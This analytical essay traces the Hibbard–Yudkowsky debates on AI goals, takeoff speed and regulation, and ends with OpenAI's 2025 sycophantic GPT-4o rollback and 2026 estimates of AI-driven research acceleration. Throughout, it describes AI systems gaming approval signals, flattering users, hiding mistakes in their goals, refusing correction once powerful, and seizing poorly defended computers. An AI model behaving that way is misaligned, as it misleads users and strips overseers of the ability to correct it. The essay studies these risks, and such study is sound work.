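Hibbard replied on May 30 that Yudkowsky had described a crude reflex, and that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of one's actions. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that people tend to be happy when they have a loving family, food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. He compared the machine to a baby, which at first values only its mother's warmth, milk and smiles but comes to value her in many other ways as it learns. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered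 giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This answers the objection about drugs fairly well. A farsighted machine has a reason not to use a drug that leads to years of misery it will be able to see. But this reasoning does not rule out a drug with no bad effects.

The reply is much weaker against the mannequin example. Hibbard would not want the doll because he cares about his wife, and evolution gave him the capacity to care about more than sounds. A machine whose only basic value is the output of a recognizer has no such attachment. It would use its model of the world to predict what produces that output, and if a mannequin factory produces more of it than family life does, better prediction makes the machine more likely to choose the factory.

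In reply, Hibbard also pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument could be used against any value defined by things a machine can sense. He had written a few days earlier that the alternative, a goal such as "universal altruism", exists only in words, which mean nothing to a machine until it has connected them with experience. He was right that the Institute's AI would also need a way to learn from the world what people wanted.

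Yudkowsky and Hibbard ended the debate in sharp disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were given to passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

### People as the judges of happiness

By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognizer. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* describes his revised design, in which two learning processes run together. One learns to recognize people and their happiness, and people reinforce it by agreeing with its judgments. The other learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced by whatever the first process currently recognizes as happiness. Hibbard thought this would be safer because intelligent machines would change the world, and a fixed recognizer would go out of date.

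He also addressed the risk that the machine would kill unhappy people to raise the average. It would go on counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible value. In the example of three people, if the one with a score of 1 dies and then counts as 0, the average falls from 6 to about 5.7. The machine would also give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and would weight the long term heavily so that it did not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure.

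The revision would catch many mistakes that people could see and object to, but it is circular because the recognizer is trained on the agreement of those it currently counts as people. If the machine started counting dolls as people, the dolls' agreement would reinforce the error.

### The tanks and the smiley faces

The dispute restarted in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter that contains his sentence about atoms. The book's editors had asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was attacking, so he had searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage and chosen the two-step proposal from 2001.

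Yudkowsky compared it with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and found that it classified the rest perfectly. The Pentagon then reported that the network did no better than chance in its own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy weather from sunshine. Testing it on the unused photographs hadn't revealed the mistake because the weather differed in the same way in those photographs.

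Yudkowsky (2012) wrote in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the chapter, that the story "may be apocryphal" and that he could not find a first-hand report, though he considered such failures a real concern for anyone building neural networks. In a commentary published with that version, the philosopher Colin Allen said he remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and did not find it enlightening. He complained that anyone building a safe AI needs to know what to do instead, and that Yudkowsky did not tell them.

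According to the chapter, a network trained on smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligence with that network hard-wired as its basic value might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In the thread *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected on June 5 that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, so Yudkowsky was attributing someone else's failure to him. He argued that any technology good enough to build a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. He also said Yudkowsky should criticize the 2004 design, which had replaced the one Yudkowsky quoted.

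Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the tanks illustrated a general problem with learning from labeled examples, and that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoided it. He argued that a young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that such faces don't count. By the time it can, the vast number of faces it has made outweighs a person's frantic frowns. He also rejected the idea of an AI that reads its own instructions and returns them if they are not what its makers meant, writing that "the AI *is* the code."

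On June 7, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to choose whether reinforcement learning failed to produce intelligence or produced unfriendly intelligence. Hibbard thought the smiley-face story assumed both, since it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), the web page where he collected the exchange, Hibbard called these "obvious contradictory assumptions" and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

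### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction in his second reply, on June 12, by distinguishing the ability to tell two things apart from the decision to put them in different groups. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from one of an empty forest because the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine which photographs belong together. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, they could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and they would have been dismayed if the network had learned to detect tanks instead.

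His example uses a small set of training data with three human smiles labeled "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, labeled "minus". Later, as a superintelligence, the AI meets two new smiles and three smiley faces, along with galaxies and tiny factories. At least two rules fit everything it was taught:

| What the AI sees | Rule: a smiling person | Rule: anything with the shape of a smile |
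|---|---|---|
| Three smiles in training | Plus | Plus |
| Twelve other things in training | Minus | Minus |
| Two new human smiles | Plus | Plus |
| Three smiley faces | Minus | Plus |

An AI that had learned the second rule would know that smiley faces are not people, but it would have no reason to treat the difference as important. Yudkowsky concluded that neither computing power nor "brute intelligence" could solve the problem.

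Many different rules can fit the same labeled examples. If a picture has ten pixels, each black or white, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting them into two groups. After fifteen pictures are labeled, 2¹⁰⁰⁹ of those ways still agree with every label. A learner can choose among them only because its design favors some rules over others.

In his last message, on June 15, Hibbard pointed out that people face the same difficulty and overcome it. They constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things, and there is "pretty unanimous consensus" about what counts as human. He took reinforcement learning to be a broad description of how any mind learns from success and failure, not a particular program. He argued that human brains fit this description and learn the consensus, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn it too if its classifications were reinforced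 for agreeing with people's. He accepted one correction, that it is better to say a machine should "classify in the same way humans do" than to say it should "recognize" happiness, which implies that the answer is in the data.

The argument from human agreement shows that the task is possible, but Hibbard's own 2004 paper suggests why a machine might not do it the way we do. He wrote that evolution had given human brains "prior biases" about the world that make learning efficient. Two children who see the same few dogs form much the same idea of a dog, partly because their brains are similar. A machine would need biases that led it to the same conclusions, and Hibbard expected these to come from various branches of AI research, which had not yet produced them.

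The consensus is also strongest on cases people already know. Hibbard expected people to move their minds into machines, and his first condition for a fair test was that the AI should keep relearning what counts as human as people changed. People today have no settled view on whether a copied mind is the same person, or whether a simplified copy is a person, so an AI could agree with everyone about smiley faces and still make serious mistakes about copied minds.

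Yudkowsky tried to apply his objection to the 2004 design as well, replacing the smiley faces with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" An AI that seeks people's agreement has to recognize agreement, and the same problem arises there. Hibbard repeated that a machine would learn the consensus, but he did not explain what would stop it from counting the speakers as agreement.

The missing explanation matters because Hibbard's other safeguards depend on it. His six conditions for a fair test included averaging happiness so that the machine had no reason to change the number of people, giving the dead the lowest value, and giving unhappiness extra weight. Suppose a machine kills all eight billion people and counts each of them at −10 forever. It then builds eight trillion happy dolls and counts each as a person at +1. The average, with totals in billions, is (8,000 − 80) / 8,008, or about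 0.99. If the living people had averaged 0.5, the machine has nearly doubled its score. If it had classified the dolls correctly, killing everyone would have given it the worst possible score. Yudkowsky dismissed the conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which is unfair, since they would prevent real mistakes in a machine that correctly identified people.

Yudkowsky also claimed too much. He told Hibbard that Hibbard's proposal would destroy the world, but he had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must learn the wrong rule. He had established only that labeled examples do not by themselves guarantee that a machine learns the intended rule, and that its success while weak is poor evidence of what it will do when strong. Hibbard asked twice for a general proof and did not get one.

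Yudkowsky agreed to add a footnote in response to the complaint about dates. He kept the 2001 quotation because he thought the later paper had no passage that outside readers could follow as easily, and he saw no relevant difference between the designs. The published note directs readers to Hibbard's reply and describes the two-part system. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories*. He uses the term for a category that seems so simple to a programmer that they expect a machine to learn it from a few examples, but that depends on a great many human values. Hibbard kept working on the problem and had written a paper called "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" by the time Muehlhauser (2015) interviewed him for MIRI in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

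### An AI that corrects its makers' errors

From 2001, the Institute's answer to misdefined goals was to assume that programmers would make mistakes and to design an AI that could find them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content is the AI's judgments about what helps and harms people. Acquisition is how it learns and revises those judgments. Structure is the part of its design that gives it the goal of learning them and repairing faults in how it learns.

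Suppose the programmers tell the AI that happy people smile. If the AI has nothing else to go on, it can never correct the mistake. An AI with a good method of acquisition revises the statement when somebody explains that a drugged man who smiles is not what the programmers meant. The method itself may be bad, perhaps because the AI believes whoever spoke last. Structure is supposed to let the AI recognize that its makers did not want it to learn this way. The uncertain goals that the Institute prescribed for the green-paint AI are part of structure.

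The AI was eventually supposed to work out what Friendliness is by studying people. According to Hibbard's 2003 critique, it would have to separate each mind into three layers: what all people share, traits such as height or temperament that vary around an average, and what is unique to one person. It would then use the first two layers to "converge to normative altruism". Hibbard thought only a superintelligence could apply this definition, which left open what would guide the AI until then.

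Yudkowsky replied that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it might as well do what a programmer told it, perhaps with a veto of its own. On May 11, 2003, Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that this one would need contact with large numbers of people to learn what they had in common. It could get some of that contact by reading and listening, so his objection does not defeat the plan, but it does show that somebody has to decide how the AI should learn before the AI can correct anything. A mistake at that stage may affect how it understands every later correction.

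Hibbard also thought the Institute's theory of safety included features of ordinary intelligence. Its guidelines required an AI to model the process that had created it, which he said any intelligent mind would do anyway. But an AI may know exactly how its programmers made a mistake and have no motive to undo it, and the Institute meant the AI's structure to supply that motive.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had given up most of this. He told Hibbard that *Creating Friendly AI* was a "legitimate example of what not to do", and that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it he would still call correct, apart from one standard piece of mathematics. He said it was much easier to identify wrong answers than to give right ones, and he stood by some of the paper's criticisms of other designs.

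### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the Institute's definition of Friendliness in May 2004. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Somebody who knows that the diamond is in box B does not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, rather than what he asks for.

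The AI would extend this to everybody by trying to predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if people had also matured together, since nobody's values develop in isolation. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the decision, so it is not part of his volition.

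Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI cautious about acting on its prediction of what Fred would want. "Spread" is unpredictability, when Fred might want any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now. The more spread, muddle or distance there is, the less the AI should do based on its prediction.

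A strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of people could cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so the agreement it looks for is not a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose the AI predicts that we, after growing far beyond what we are now, would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't yet understand. Yudkowsky wrote that this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

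This is a better target than smiles, since almost nobody would, on reflection, want to be replaced by mannequins. But it does not solve the problem the mannequins illustrate, as Yudkowsky himself said. An AI that misidentified human volition would be no safer than one that misidentified happiness. Yudkowsky ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" below the harder task of ensuring that a powerful AI pursues the chosen target and nothing else. He illustrated the harder task with the smiley faces, and with an AI that values presses of a reward button and covers the solar system with computer memory recording ever-larger rewards.

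Hibbard attacked that weakness in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005). He credited the proposal with removing undefined terms such as "good" and "mistaken". But he noted that Yudkowsky had mocked his idea of recognizing human emotions, yet relied on his own AI to recognize human screams. The Institute had not explained why its system could do this reliably if other systems could not.

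Hibbard doubted that people's predicted wishes would converge, because any forecast of the future is so uncertain. Yudkowsky had allowed for this with the safe shutdown, but Hibbard replied that a shutdown would not stop other people from building a superintelligence by other means, which was part of his case for regulation. He complained again that nothing specified the values that would guide the AI while it was developing. The Institute held that it would build a powerful optimization process, not a mind, and would not need such values. Hibbard thought intelligence without reinforcement learning might be too inefficient to be possible.

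He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change as it rewrote itself. The theorem shows that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. This objection is weak because the statement the Institute wanted to prove need not be one of them.

Hibbard said the proposal resembled his own. He argued that predicting what people will come to want is part of being intelligent, and that apart from this, both designs find out what is good for each person, combine the results and give extra weight to harm. The important difference, in his view, was that his machine would keep responding to people indefinitely, whereas he understood the Institute's to compute a final answer in advance. Yudkowsky's text is more flexible than that. In it, the AI is meant to leave options open where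 people have not yet decided, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself. The two designs still disagree about whom to learn from, since Hibbard's machine learns from how living people react, and Yudkowsky's from how wiser versions of them would react. Hibbard's approach has the weakness that living people can be fooled or drugged, and Yudkowsky's that nobody can ask the wiser versions whether the AI has understood them.

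### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran a small test of training on human approval. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

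OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

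The episode supports Yudkowsky on his main point against Hibbard. The developers meant the ratings to measure how well an answer served the user, but the model learned to produce something else that also earned good ratings. The trial could not expose the error because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused it. The approval came from real people, not from a doll or a speaker, so even perfect recognition of human agreement would not have helped.

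Hibbard's 2004 paper gives him a partial defense, because it warned against pursuing immediate pleasure at the cost of later unhappiness. A rating given seconds after an answer mostly measures immediate pleasure. A signal collected a year later, from people whose lives had gone better or worse after taking the advice, would be closer to what he proposed, though much harder to obtain. The episode also supported his confidence that people would keep correcting the machine, since users complained and OpenAI acted within days.

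The comparison does not extend to the machine's power. GPT-4o could not resist the withdrawal, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it tried. Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to prevent correction, whereas GPT-4o misbehaved openly while OpenAI could still replace it. The ratings were also only one of several influences on the model, and OpenAI's explanation of how those influences interacted is its own judgment, not the result of a published experiment.

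## How fast the AI would improve, and whether anyone could step in

People can survive a mistake in an AI's goals if they notice it, agree on what to do and act while the AI is still too weak to stop them. OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and the model did not become more capable in the meantime. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would improve itself during such a delay.

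Suppose a team needs two weeks to notice such a mistake and another week to agree on a repair. If the AI's ability doubles every year, it will be about 4 percent more capable by then than when the team switched it on. If its ability doubles every day, it will be about two million times more capable and may be able to refuse the repair.

Slow improvement does not guarantee safety, because an AI might hide a mistake in its goals for years, or its owners might leave it running because it makes money. Fast improvement does no harm if the goals are right, but the Institute expected programmers to make mistakes, so it mattered how much time they would have to correct them.

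### Cautious designers and cautious forecasters

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could pass human ability quickly because it could rewrite its own program, add more computers and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He expected it to gain physical power soon afterward. An AI that could work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines and order the parts from commercial laboratories, one to make the DNA and another to turn it into protein. It would then have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories filled its orders.

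The protein example looks weaker now, because DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020 and no such nanotechnology followed. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant a mind more intelligent than people, which would use the solution in ways that a program for predicting shapes can't. Even so, the laboratory work needed to get from an idea to a working machine has turned out to involve more than waiting for a delivery.

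He wanted designers to plan for the fast case whether or not they expected it. His comparison with the cautious accountant and the cautious engineer of a bridge goes with a table of opposite assumptions, which in simpler words runs as follows:

| Question | A cautious forecaster assumes | A cautious designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with help from people or work in the real world | Rapidly and by itself |
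| How intelligent must it be before improvement takes off? | Nearly as intelligent as a person | It needs no general intelligence |
| How long does the rise take? | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to reach superintelligence |
| What changes must its Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in its intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Does it need people? | Yes, it works within the world economy | No, it has its own nanotechnology |
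| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, someone can pull the plug on the first version | No, one unrecoverable error is too many |

The number of people affected was another reason to plan for the fast case. A traffic-control AI could affect the lives of a few million people, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. With six billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of the more powerful AI puts six million lives at stake on average, about as many as a traffic-control AI that is certain to exist. Yudkowsky did not claim that such arithmetic could decide everything, and he warned that designers could make their assumptions so cautious that the problem became impossible to solve.

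Yudkowsky openly treated the right-hand column as both a safety margin and a prediction from the start. Three pages after the table, he wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because it was the cautious assumption, but also because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario". He used "default" for the scenario in which a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology by the quickest possible route.

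The table does not support this prediction. If its six cautious assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all six would be true only one time in 64. A designer can sensibly prepare for all six at once, but predicting them all requires evidence for each. The assumptions are not really independent, since an AI that improved within hours would also be harder to switch off. But that makes most of the forecast depend on speed, and the evidence for speed was an argument about what self-improving programs might do, made when nobody had built one.

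### Planning for the fast case anyway

Goertzel did not share the prediction. In October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians in *'friendly AI' research* that Goertzel seemed to be picturing a Friendly AI that passed human intelligence but improved slowly and still worked within a human economy. The builders of such an AI could find a mistake in one version and correct it in the next.

Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or to get him to agree that it was worth "overdesigning" for one. Goertzel could accept the overdesign without changing his forecast. Overdesigning is good advice if the extra work takes little time, and Yudkowsky estimated that it would take less than a tenth of the programming hours spent on the rest of the AI. If it took far longer, a careless team might finish first while a careful one prepared for a rapid rise that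 never came.

The next day the Australian writer Damien Broderick told the list he thought conventional AI researchers would find all this premature, as if the designers of a horse and buggy were fitting a windshield that could survive the sound barrier, though he added that this was not his own view. Yudkowsky (2000) said it reminded him of an old objection to grey goo, that a machine escaping into nature would be like a car going wild and learning to live off tree sap. He wrote that he would start worrying on "the day cars learn to reproduce", and replied about the buggy, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..."

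The joke is fair, because a buggy that could redesign itself might reach the sound barrier without further help from its makers. But it also suggests waiting to worry until someone builds one. The Institute planned to build the self-improving machine itself, so it had more reason than most people to worry early.

### A brake inside the machine

*Creating Friendly AI* includes a plan for slowing an AI down, which Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent". The AI counts the improvements it has made to itself since its programmers last confirmed that it still looked all right. Long-term growth is normally worth, say, +1,000 points to it. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, further growth is worth −100, so the AI stops seeking it and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the value of growth drops to −10,000 and the AI suspends itself until they arrive.

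An AI making one improvement a second would reach the limit in about 14 hours. A programmer who spent a minute checking each change would need more than 800 hours to check them all. The brake therefore gives people time only if they can judge the AI's behavior as a whole, without reading every change.

A controlled ascent also works only if the AI wants it to. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that understood the purpose of a controlled ascent would probably be Friendly enough to improve itself safely at any speed. He saw the control as mainly useful for an AI that knew it might be flawed but didn't yet understand how. He also insisted that the ascent be fast, because if a careful project paused for longer than its lead over its rivals, one of them would overtake it and determine the future.

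### The argument about speed in May 2003

Hibbard's critique of the Institute's guidelines started an argument on SL4 that soon split into many threads. On May 23, 2003, Goertzel suggested that the most important disagreement was about speed. Some members thought that a hard takeoff, following a radical insight into AI design, was reasonably likely. Others expected people to approach real AI gradually, which would leave time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while much of the Institute's advice was for a hard one. He himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

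Hibbard accepted the diagnosis three days later. He agreed that intelligence would eventually increase very quickly, but he thought the first intelligent machines were perhaps decades away and expected years or decades more to pass before the rapid increase. One reason was that good judgment takes time to learn. People need decades of experience for their intelligence to mature, and higher animals generally take longer than lower ones. A superintelligence might learn faster than a person but also have much more to learn.

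His other reason was the "grounding problem", his argument against the Institute that words mean nothing to a machine without experience. He thought that no research at the time was making real progress on it, and that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it had experienced how they look, sound, smell and feel. Today's language models count against this argument, since they can reason usefully about horses without having smelled or touched one. His forecast has held up better, since more than two decades passed before machines could do much of a programmer's work.

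Hibbard also doubted that anyone could keep an intelligent machine secret for long in a wealthy, open society full of whistleblowers. His argument depended on this, because the public can't demand rules for a machine it doesn't know about.

### Prohibit, regulate or build first

Participants mostly chose policies that fitted their forecasts. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in April 2000 for "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent machines. Relinquishment does not require a slow takeoff, because a successful ban would prevent any takeoff, but almost everyone would have to obey the ban.

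Yudkowsky objected that Joy kept writing about what "we" must do, as if humanity could make such a decision together. He suggested a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses. If law-abiding countries held back from building AI, computers would keep improving until a country or group that ignored the ban could build one, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement could too. He also thought that fear made people reject any necessary risk. They might turn down a plan with a 20 percent risk of destruction in favor of one with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk, even though the second plan's overall risk is about 86 percent.

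The arithmetic is right, but he invented the numbers. If the ban had a good chance of working, or if building AI carried a risk much greater than 20 percent, the same calculation would support Joy's position.

Hibbard agreed that a ban was impossible, because people would want the wealth and leisure that AI would bring. Instead, he wanted the government to regulate AI through an agency that would inspect projects and enforce the rules. He expected the dangerous machines to be $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. This is much closer to today's industry than the idea of a hacker in a basement. It also makes regulation more practical, since huge computers are easier for inspectors to find.

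Yudkowsky had argued against regulation in 2001. He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to make an AI Friendly. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it might do more harm by forcing its ideas on the others. He expected Congress to pass something like Asimov's laws. He wrote that even good rules would be hard to enforce, just as a law requiring programmers to write well-organized code would produce code that only looked well organized.

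Hibbard answered that government had employed plenty of brilliant people, including those on the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince regulators their machines were safe. Projects that broke the law would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while the government could spend enormous sums on a safe AI. The federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, and he thought a frightened public might support spending a comparable amount.

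His answer about other countries was weaker. He called them "a disturbing problem" but hoped that democracies would cooperate and non-democracies would gradually disappear, which looks less likely now than it did in 2003. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 1, without calculating it. But he did not want rules until somebody achieved a breakthrough, because he thought they would only get in the way of research before then.

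Waiting to regulate AI until machines show real intelligence works only in a soft takeoff. Hibbard acknowledged that regulation would come too late if the Singularity arrived too quickly for the public to react. If a machine went from unimpressive to superintelligent over a weekend, a government that had waited could do nothing about it.

The Institute wanted to build Friendly AI first, an approach it called "selective support" because it meant speeding up a preferred technology instead of trying to stop the others. This approach needed no political majority, and a Friendly superintelligence could then protect people from nanotechnology and badly designed AIs.

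Yudkowsky had another reason not to delay. He argued that faster computers would make an AI easier to build, because brute force could replace insight, but no easier to make Friendly. Each year of delay would therefore let less capable researchers into the race. With enough computing power, a team could breed an AI by simulated evolution, and a project that ignored Friendliness would gain an advantage. In that case, he thought humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

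The plan to build first is sound only if the builders know how to make the AI Friendly. If they don't, they cause the disaster sooner. The plan also gives every group that trusts its own theory a reason to hurry, and each group that hurries leaves the others less time. Hibbard objected on political grounds too, accusing the Institute of contempt for the democratic process. He compared its members to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while distrusting ordinary people.

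Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, thought the disagreement over policy could lead to a war that killed billions. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he expected people to split into Cosmists, who would want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects far beyond human ability), and Terrans, who would consider the risk to humanity too great. The Terrans would attack before the machines became too powerful to stop, and both sides would use late twenty-first-century weapons. Leitl had used the same reasoning to propose preemptive nuclear strikes on dangerous projects.

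De Garis's forecast depends on a slow takeoff, because people would need years to see the artilects coming, take sides and arm themselves. In a hard takeoff, there would be no time to organize a war, and most people would never get to choose a side.

### One project or a whole economy

In November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors considering UberTool, a company that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. It will keep the improvements secret while its engineers use them to build still better tools, and will emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small team of AIs, or a single one, should have a better chance.

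Hanson's best evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart described how people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to build them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and linked text. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group take over the world, Engelbart's team should at least have pulled ahead. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools.

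Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software on a trip to the future would have helped Engelbart much.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. The gap grows when early wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms buy from one another, use the same standards, or learn one another's secrets. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry led to much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, which he took as a good sign for the future.

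Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He titled a later post in the exchange "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

Recursivity can remove a limit on how much better tools speed up work. Suppose an engineer's day has ten hours of work, and better tools can speed up only the two spent on tasks such as typing and filing. Even perfect tools leave eight hours of thinking, so the engineer can become at most 1.25 times as fast. If a machine does the thinking too, a better machine shortens all ten hours, and the limit disappears. But if any part of the work can't be hurried, such as one hour spent waiting for an experiment, even the most intelligent machine possible can make the work only ten times as fast.

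Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that took over the Internet's poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs. He also thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Engelbart had been to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

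Yudkowsky's best evidence is the human brain, which shows that a change in intelligence can matter far more than a change in tools. It is weaker evidence that one AI project would get far ahead of the others. Hunters could learn to farm by watching farmers, but chimpanzees could not copy a human brain. Rivals can steal an AI program or hire away the people who wrote it, so AI looks more like farming in this respect, as Hanson expected. But rivals would keep up only if secrets leaked faster than the leader improved, and Engelbart's failure is little evidence about that, because his tools never did the thinking.

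Yudkowsky reminded Hanson that even an AI more powerful than everyone else could be Friendly. One project pulling ahead would be dangerous mainly because no rival could contain its AI if the AI's goals were wrong.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the argument about recursivity measurable by asking whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training hardware stayed fixed. They called this self-sustaining acceleration.

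Their condition multiplies three quantities. The first is how much the efficiency of AI programs improves when research effort increases. They put this at about 1, because both have been roughly tripling every year. Another is how much capability rises with efficiency, which they put at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many tests. The hardest to estimate is how much useful research effort rises with capability. If we call it *r*, progress sustains its own acceleration when

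1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1

so *r* has to be above about 0.15. In other words, one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the real figure had been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

At 9 percent the product is about 0.59. If researchers found an extra 1 percent of effort, the better AI would add about 0.59 percent more, that would add another 0.34 percent, and the total would level off at about 2.4 percent. AI would contribute to its own improvement, but the process would stop without more people or hardware. Above 15 percent, each addition would be larger than the one before.

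Cunningham and colleagues found signs that the figure had been rising, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The estimate relies heavily on what engineers say about their own productivity, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power their AI researchers use.

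Even an acceleration that sustained itself for a while could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing. If AI becomes extremely good at improving one but can't improve the other, it can cut the total from 100 to just over 50 and no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. AI might also become much better at improving AI programs without becoming much better at the other work an economy needs. Such an AI would be far less powerful than the one Yudkowsky imagined, though its progress could bring a machine closer to that power.

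The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not cross the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is two years of progress in one year. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reached a different conclusion, which it published in November. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

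If the sources of the extra speed simply add up, each year Anthropic makes the one year of progress it would have made at the old rate, plus 0.8 years from AI and 0.2 years from everything else. This is a large effect, and it came within about a year, but it is nothing like a hard takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also requires the acceleration to continue without new hardware and staff, and these figures don't show that it would.

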